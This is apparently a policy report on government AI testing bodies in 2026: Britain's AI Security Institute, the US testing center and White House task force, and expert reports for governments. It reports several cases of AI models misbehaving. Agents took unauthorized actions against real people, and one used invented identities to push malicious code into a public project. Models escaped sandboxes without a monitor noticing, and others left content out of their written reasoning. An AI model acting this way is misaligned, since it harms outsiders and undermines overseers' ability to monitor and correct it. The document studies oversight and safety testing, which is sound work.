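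Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. Companies at the summit agreed that governments should help test new models, but the commitment was voluntary. By February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing, and by May it had more than 30 researchers, according to the list of posts on its website.

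The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute and renamed it in February 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), Adam Beaumont, the institute's director at the time, described the change as a shift to a more focused remit. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has also kept the institute. AISI has outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party, the kind of event that ended OTA.

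### Why researchers accept lower pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, and teams for policy, strategy and operations. It receives £66 million a year. The £360 million reported by The Star is the government's total backing, which would last about five and a half years at the current rate. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

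The institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts recruitment among the institute's successes.

The work itself probably explains much of this. AISI's researchers can examine a model before release with some of its safeguards switched off, which most university researchers cannot do. They can also publish. In December 2025, *Science* published their study of how AI persuades people, which had more than 76,000 participants. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", so they need not give up industry pay for good. An ordinary department could not offer the same access even if it raised its salaries. If companies stopped sharing their models, AISI would lose its best evidence and much of its appeal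 to recruits.

The institute's leadership has changed several times. Hogarth was still chair in mid-2026. Jade Leung, previously its chief technology officer, became vice-chair that September. In November, the directors were Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell.

### How a finding reaches a minister

The process starts with a company's consent. The British government has broad agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere that each include a commitment to work with AISI. Google DeepMind's research partnership with the institute covers shared data and joint publications, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

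AISI's researchers test what the model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and whether it behaves as intended when it works alone. A team of experts tests the safeguards by trying to get past them, as a determined criminal might.

AISI tells developers privately about the weaknesses it finds. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tests safeguards, said companies try to fix the problems and report back. Work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Beaumont. A company can repair a safeguard much faster than a legislature can pass a law, so private reports may prevent more harm than a public one would. But AISI cannot order a repair or delay a release.

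The institute also briefs officials. In 2025 it ran exercises with national security agencies and other parts of government to prepare them for new capabilities and help them coordinate in a crisis. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the National Cyber Security Centre and defense science agencies among the institute's close partners.

Personal appointments give AISI more direct access to the prime minister. Leung advised Keir Starmer on AI while serving as AISI's chief technology officer. Under Burnham, Ollie Ilott, a former AISI director, leads an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Leung became the taskforce's security advisor when she became AISI's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).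 OTA had to wait for a committee chair to request a study, whereas AISI's vice-chair works with the prime minister's own AI team. But an adviser so close to a government may find it harder to contradict that government in public.

Publication usually comes last, and AISI decides what to leave out.

### The test of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

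Mythos continued the steady improvement AISI had seen on short hacking puzzles, but it was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps. One of AISI's simulations has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The larger improvement on these simulations mattered to officials because a real intruder has to link many steps together.

Without AISI, British officials would have had to rely on Anthropic's account or on whatever American officials chose to share. AISI's test on a simulated network gave ministers independent evidence that the danger was more than a marketing claim, though it couldn't fully show how Mythos would perform against a company whose security staff were actively defending it.

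AISI reported on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, while GAO took 17 months to report on generative AI. AISI could move quickly because it had already built the tests. By March it had tried seven other models on simulated networks, so it had results to compare with those of Mythos. It may also have received the model before the announcement.

By early May, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, so officials could treat Mythos as a special case for only a few weeks.

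### Two reports on where the models are heading

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025 to show officials how AI capabilities were changing overall, since a test of one model reveals little about the trend. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from less than 5% to more than 40% over the same two years. They also outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and helped beginners do laboratory work they could not do before.

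Safeguards improved too. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards and several hours for a later-generation model, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. The UK government stressed that these controlled tests did not predict the future or measure risk in ordinary use. It also said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. Within eight months, an accident at AISI showed that this was no longer true.

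The second report, from December 2026, was about supervising AI systems. Companies often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from this and other evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, AISI had interviewed 25 experts for a report on how oversight might weaken (introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). It then looked for signs of this in its pre-deployment tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

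The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized the main numbers in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has less to read if the model can solve such problems without writing any. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

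In another experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

That 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI had tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so monitoring is still useful, but ministers can't rely on it to catch every escape. AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

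### An accident during testing

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests put outsiders at risk. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models working as agents with internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A project maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

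Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions and nine of the ten runs in which they occurred. It took part in 43 runs, so about one in five included an unauthorized action, compared with 8% for all models together. This rate is little evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, some of its task instructions were faulty, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

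AISI accepted much of the blame. It had first let agents use the internet when models were weaker, and admitted that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough, an example of the pacing problem that Britain created it to deal with. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no real-time monitoring designed for the test. A general security alarm detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

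Anticipating criticism, the institute argued that it exists to uncover this kind of behavior. The argument is only partly convincing, because AISI was testing something else and noticed the behavior only when the alarm went off. It deserves more credit for its openness. It published a detailed account in August, warned people the agents had contacted and said it planned an outside review by METR. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators had wondered whether such incidents were stunts to show off developers' new tools. AISI sells no models, so readers have less reason to suspect it of that.

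AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, with help from the NCSC. It could resume most of its work by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes were necessary, but for about two months ministers had less new evidence on some of the risks that worried them most.

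### Which decisions changed

Evidence that AISI's work reached powerful people is easier to find than evidence that it changed a law. In the clearest example, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham on November 29, 2026, and Downing Street published the four-page text, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the next day.

That same day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027. It also reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance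 faster than humans can* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story, reported that Burnham cited an AISI finding that AI's role in improving AI had grown much faster in recent months.

Few other interfaces can get a technical finding to a head of government so directly. But Burnham's call for an agreement binds no company or country, and he might have made it without the letter.

The link to domestic policy is weaker. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government announced changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to AI incidents in October 2026. AISI had disclosed its accident two months earlier, which may have influenced the plans, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. In its factsheet, the government promised that the Trends Report would inform policy decisions, but it didn't name any. Beaumont's list of ten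 achievements for 2025 doesn't include a law or regulation.

AISI has had a more visible effect on how other governments organize themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, some of them set up with British help. Leung visited Australia's leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. Olivia Shen, an Australian policy researcher who helped organize the visit, called AISI a template for others. This influence would be of limited value, though, if governments tested AI but did not act on the results.

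Some members of Parliament want stronger rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments from companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In mid-November, AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model.

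### What AISI does not learn, or does not publish

The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how leading models are trained, but the institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be partly right, since a company can explain its methods in general terms without handing over its data or records. AISI has also tested the systems that some companies use to monitor their models internally, so its work extends well beyond finished models.

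Still, the missing information limits what AISI can explain. If a model deceives people in a test, researchers can report how often it does so, but without the training records they will find it hard to say what caused the deception or whether the next model will do the same. Policymakers would need to know this to write a rule about training methods.

AISI shares much of its work only with certain companies and government agencies. There is a good case for this when a report explains how to misuse a model or describes a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Secrecy can also protect a company's commercial plans. The December monitoring report includes a recent model, identified only as DERWENT, that escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI did not disclose who made it, so readers can use the result to follow the trend but not to hold the developer responsible.

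AISI could ease this problem by publishing how many serious weaknesses it reported each year and how many the developers fixed. These counts would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Members of Parliament with security clearance could examine the private reports, as a parliamentary committee already does with the work of the intelligence agencies.

### Testers who used to work for the companies

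Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. He sold his stake after he joined to avoid a conflict of interest, the most obvious one at the top of the institute. He called the decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and its value was approaching $900 billion by May 2026.

Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior researchers at AISI came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The revolving-door worry therefore applies to AISI too. Rules on shareholdings do not address it, so AISI also needs rules on job negotiations and on who may test a former employer's models.

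Onwurah's letter raised the related case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who helped organize the Bletchley summit. Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. The letter contained no accusation against AISI, but the case shows that the people who move between the top of British AI policy and the companies are a small group who know one another well.

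AISI's publications do not suggest that it goes easy on its partners. It named both Anthropic and OpenAI in its account of the July accident, and both companies' models did badly in parts of the monitoring report. These publications offer only limited reassurance, though, because outsiders cannot see what AISI left out.

### Seventeen days without early access

AISI's access to new models depends on more than goodwill between it and the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted American systems secured before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted another explanation: "Because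 they're American companies."

Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), cited an October 11 Telegraph report that the White House had dropped its request. Access had been in doubt for 17 days. AISI kept working during that time, and on September 28 it published a test in which GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The delay did little lasting damage, but it showed that Britain's best source of information depends on a foreign government as well as on private companies.

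Parliament could require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. That would help if a company lost interest in cooperating, but less if the US government told it to refuse. The law would probably not cover a model that its developer uses only inside the United States. Companies might also start giving AISI only what the law required. They now volunteer versions with the safeguards off, which a legislator might not think to demand.

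Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent testing firms, partly through Inspect, its free testing software. They also want it to do more research on how to verify what AI systems are doing. They admit that helping the industry would require ministers to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The proposals would make the institute useful even when companies refused to cooperate, but none of them would have given ministers an independent assessment of Mythos within a week of its announcement.

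## The US testing center and the White House's direct talks with AI companies

In September 2026 the White House wanted American agencies to review new models before Britain's AISI did. The main American office for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST. The center signed agreements with more AI companies that year, but it lost two directors, stopped publishing its results and had little visible influence on the year's biggest decisions about frontier models. Meanwhile the White House began dealing directly with the companies' leaders.

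### What the center does and what it costs

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security and foreign competitors. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the next month, gave the center a long list of tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorts them into four groups: bringing experts on frontier AI into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring new models at home and abroad, and sharing the findings with agencies, companies and standards bodies. The plan only recommends these tasks, and no statute sets out the center's duties.

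According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, heads its work on AI safety. But AISI has more than three times as many staff.

Reports of the center's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and counting half of it in each year gives a yearly total of $15 million, the figure IFP and Transformer use. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*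 (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, gives only the $10 million. That may be the better figure for November, because the loan's second year ended on September 30.

Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times the funding. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million a year is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the center's appropriation and 5.7 times its total with the loan.

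IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This overstates the need, since testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. But the center's actual budget is very small. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people before the center bought any computing power.

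### What the testing agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with NIST in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older agreements were continuing on updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

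By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never seen. Companies often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, as they do for AISI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so a specialist who knows the secret details of a weapon or a foreign hacking operation can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous.

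This is good access to the models themselves, but NIST did not announce any access to training records or to information about how companies use their models internally. The companies also take part by choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements, and did not explain why, according to Transformer.

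### A classified process and an end to publication

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director and held the job for four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns, which people attributed partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Axios wrote more cautiously that Burns was "reportedly pushed out". A government could reasonably hesitate to let someone judge a former employer's models, but AISI has accepted that risk with several senior staff. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director.

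Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview the same month, and the government was poorly prepared for it. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect essential US systems such as power and water, still had no access to the model.

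The White House then drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review the most advanced models. Politico published the draft on May 22. According to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. The order Trump signed on June 2 shortened the review period to 30 days.

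Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A company may ask whether its model qualifies. If the model does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval.

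Four weeks before the order, NIST had described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing. The order does not name CAISI and only requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under the order. The Congressional Research Service warned that important models could go unreviewed if companies declined to take part or the NSA defined the category of covered models too narrowly.

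Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" a need to rebuild what it had "hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. Some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. But the testing center had survived, so Warner's complaint applies more to Biden's policy than to the center.

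On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center as national-security concerns grew. According to Transformer, in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to keep publishing the center's research "to the extent possible", arguing that researchers and AI companies learn from the results. The center had warned businesses about serious weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

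Budd's letter is public, but it relies on the Journal's report and does not independently prove that anyone gave such an instruction. It is easier to establish that the center stopped publishing its research, which the Associated Press reported in November. The AP also reported that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

Security is a sound reason to keep some results secret, as AISI does, and the NSA may know which techniques foreign hackers still lack. That reason is much weaker for summary scores, or for Chinese models that anyone can download and test. Because AISI has kept publishing many of its findings, Americans have been learning about the abilities of American models from a British government office.

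### The restrictions on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that created no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic through export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license to export a particular product. The letter covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and the version it had made for the public, Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers.

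The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities". A second letter, dated June 26, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. According to the parts quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had considered "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product will reach someone who should not have it, and Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place. Around 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

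The department ended all the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. None of these accounts describes a test that persuaded the government to impose the controls or lift them.

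*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government later approved the model. The limit was formally a request, but a company would find it hard to refuse a government that can impose export controls instead.

Transformer has the fullest account of who made these decisions, though much of it comes from unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. It describes the Anthropic ban as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

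According to Transformer's summary, Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded. They included Lutnick, Bessent, the national cyber director and the official in charge of export controls, but not Fall, the center's director. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. June 12 was a Friday, so these meetings apparently took place after the ban had begun.

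Before that, Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and the center seems to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence, and that the center was only peripherally involved in the decision on GPT-5.6 too. As further evidence that AISI was doing the work better, Transformer notes that the companies' own reports on these models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

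Those reports may understate the center's contribution, because a company could not publish a classified finding. Transformer may be more sympathetic than most outlets to a stronger testing center, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker concerned about catastrophic AI risks. Transformer's account is still plausible, since the executive order also did not give the center the lead role.

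The center has not published its findings, which may have supported the ban, undermined it or been too uncertain to settle the matter. If they supported the ban, the president's advisers could have reached a sound decision without giving the center much credit. The available evidence shows that the administration consulted its expert testers to some extent, but not that any decision depended on their results.

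### Moving the testers closer to the White House

By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center.

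An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which had convinced the White House that the center's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. This argument is reasonable given the confusion over Mythos.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account broadly agrees with The Information's, which came from officials still in government, which makes both more credible. But neither report cites a published order, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

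Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or play down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. AISI's vice-chair also works closely with a head of government, but AISI publishes many of its results and has permanent directors. CAISI had neither safeguard in November. If someone at the White House softened one of its findings, outsiders would have no published version to compare it with.

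### The accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, did not sign.

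Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who also runs federal hiring. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around February 12, 2027.

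At the same meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael would build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

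Kupor defended this approach in an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). He argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost at once and that rules based on "a static set of knowledge" would have unintended consequences. Kupor is right to take this pacing problem seriously, but a law can require companies to report incidents or give testers access without specifying technical details that soon go out of date.

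Members of the task force met with the six companies again on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls, including ways to stop models from accessing computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

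### What direct talks gain and what they risk

The direct talks have moved quickly. If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing the accord. The task force also deals with people who can reveal what a company knows about its internal models and order changes to them, while a testing center usually deals with staff with less authority.

But executives can also choose what to tell the government. CAISSI can check a claim about what a model does by testing the model, while an official who only meets the executives has to rely on what they say. Stan lists five senior officials who took part in the December meeting, none of them from CAISSI, though its staff may have helped prepare for it. Unnamed sources told Curi that the Commerce Department already manages voluntary reviews of new models, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI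 and Google.

The outside auditors could fill part of this gap, but the companies will choose and pay them. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to established standards, and the law requires the companies to publish the auditors' opinions. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance with the accord. Curi says that Kupor and other officials believe audits and reports to company boards have serious implications under securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors. The threat of punishment could deter false statements, but it would do little about a danger that a company never mentions to investors.

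The shortened review period in the June order is the clearest sign of regulatory capture, although the evidence that industry objections caused the change is secondhand. Another concern is that the administration finished the order's voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups warned in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The signers included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian-leaning Americans for Prosperity.

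The government has also acted against the companies' wishes, interrupting Anthropic's sales for more than two weeks and delaying an OpenAI model. An agency under the industry's control would be very unlikely to do this. These cases raise a separate concern about favoritism. Anthropic was also on a Pentagon blacklist at the time of the June ban. When a decision depends on who has the president's attention, a company can gain as much from the government's hostility to a competitor as from weak rules for everyone.

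Officials and companies at the December meeting also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography, the science of secure codes, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This may well be correct, but the companies that made the discoveries have an interest in a reassuring answer. The assessment would be more credible if a testing body had published the evidence for it.

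### Proposals to fund the center and write it into law

Several proposals would give the center more money. IFP estimated in May 2026 that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year. That version could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with companies and other governments. Completing all the tasks in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was close to the $26 million figure, though officials had prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview.

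| Yearly amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | The House bill, H.R. 9363 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal center |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the assigned tasks |
| About $86 million | AISI's budget, at $1.30 to the pound |
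| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of the need |

Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363 to write the center into law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need, according to FedScoop. Transformer's sources attributed the lower figure to a House rule that kept the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. At a hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the center needed more resources to recruit experts for temporary "tours of duty". OpenAI has also called for more support for the center.

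The same bill would commission a study on moving the center out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security expertise. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety testing.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is more ambitious. Transformer reports that it would authorize $100 million and put the center in charge of licensing independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This would still improve on the White House accord, because the government would decide who was qualified to audit. The draft had little chance of passing in this Congress, mainly because most Democrats thought its limits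 on state AI laws were too broad.

The administration could act without a new law. IFP suggests shifting money within NIST, whose main research account is about $1.1 billion, or borrowing staff from universities and other agencies. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help fund NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships, but it would be a poor way to fund the testing itself, since its donors could include the companies whose models the center tests.

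None of these bills appears to have advanced since the November elections. As of early December, there was no sign that the full House or Senate had voted on H.R. 9363. Like the bill to rebuild OTA, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

Passing it would make the center harder for a president to abolish and might help it recruit staff. But Congress could still close the center by ending its funding, as it did with OTA, which was also created by statute. A larger budget would not by itself make anyone use the center's findings. To encourage their use, Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation, with sensitive details removed, and require the Commerce Department to consider the center's findings before restricting a model.

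## Expert reports written for governments: California and the International AI Safety Report

A government without a testing center can still ask scholars what they know about frontier AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did so in September 2024 after vetoing an AI safety bill, and a year later he signed a different bill that drew on the scholars' report. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 started the much larger International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts guided its 2026 edition. Neither group could demand information from companies, so both worked mainly from published evidence.

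### From a veto to a new law

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to prepare safety protocols before training a very large model, including a way to shut it down completely. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, and a new state board would have updated the rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted Newsom's veto message in its analysis of the next bill. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

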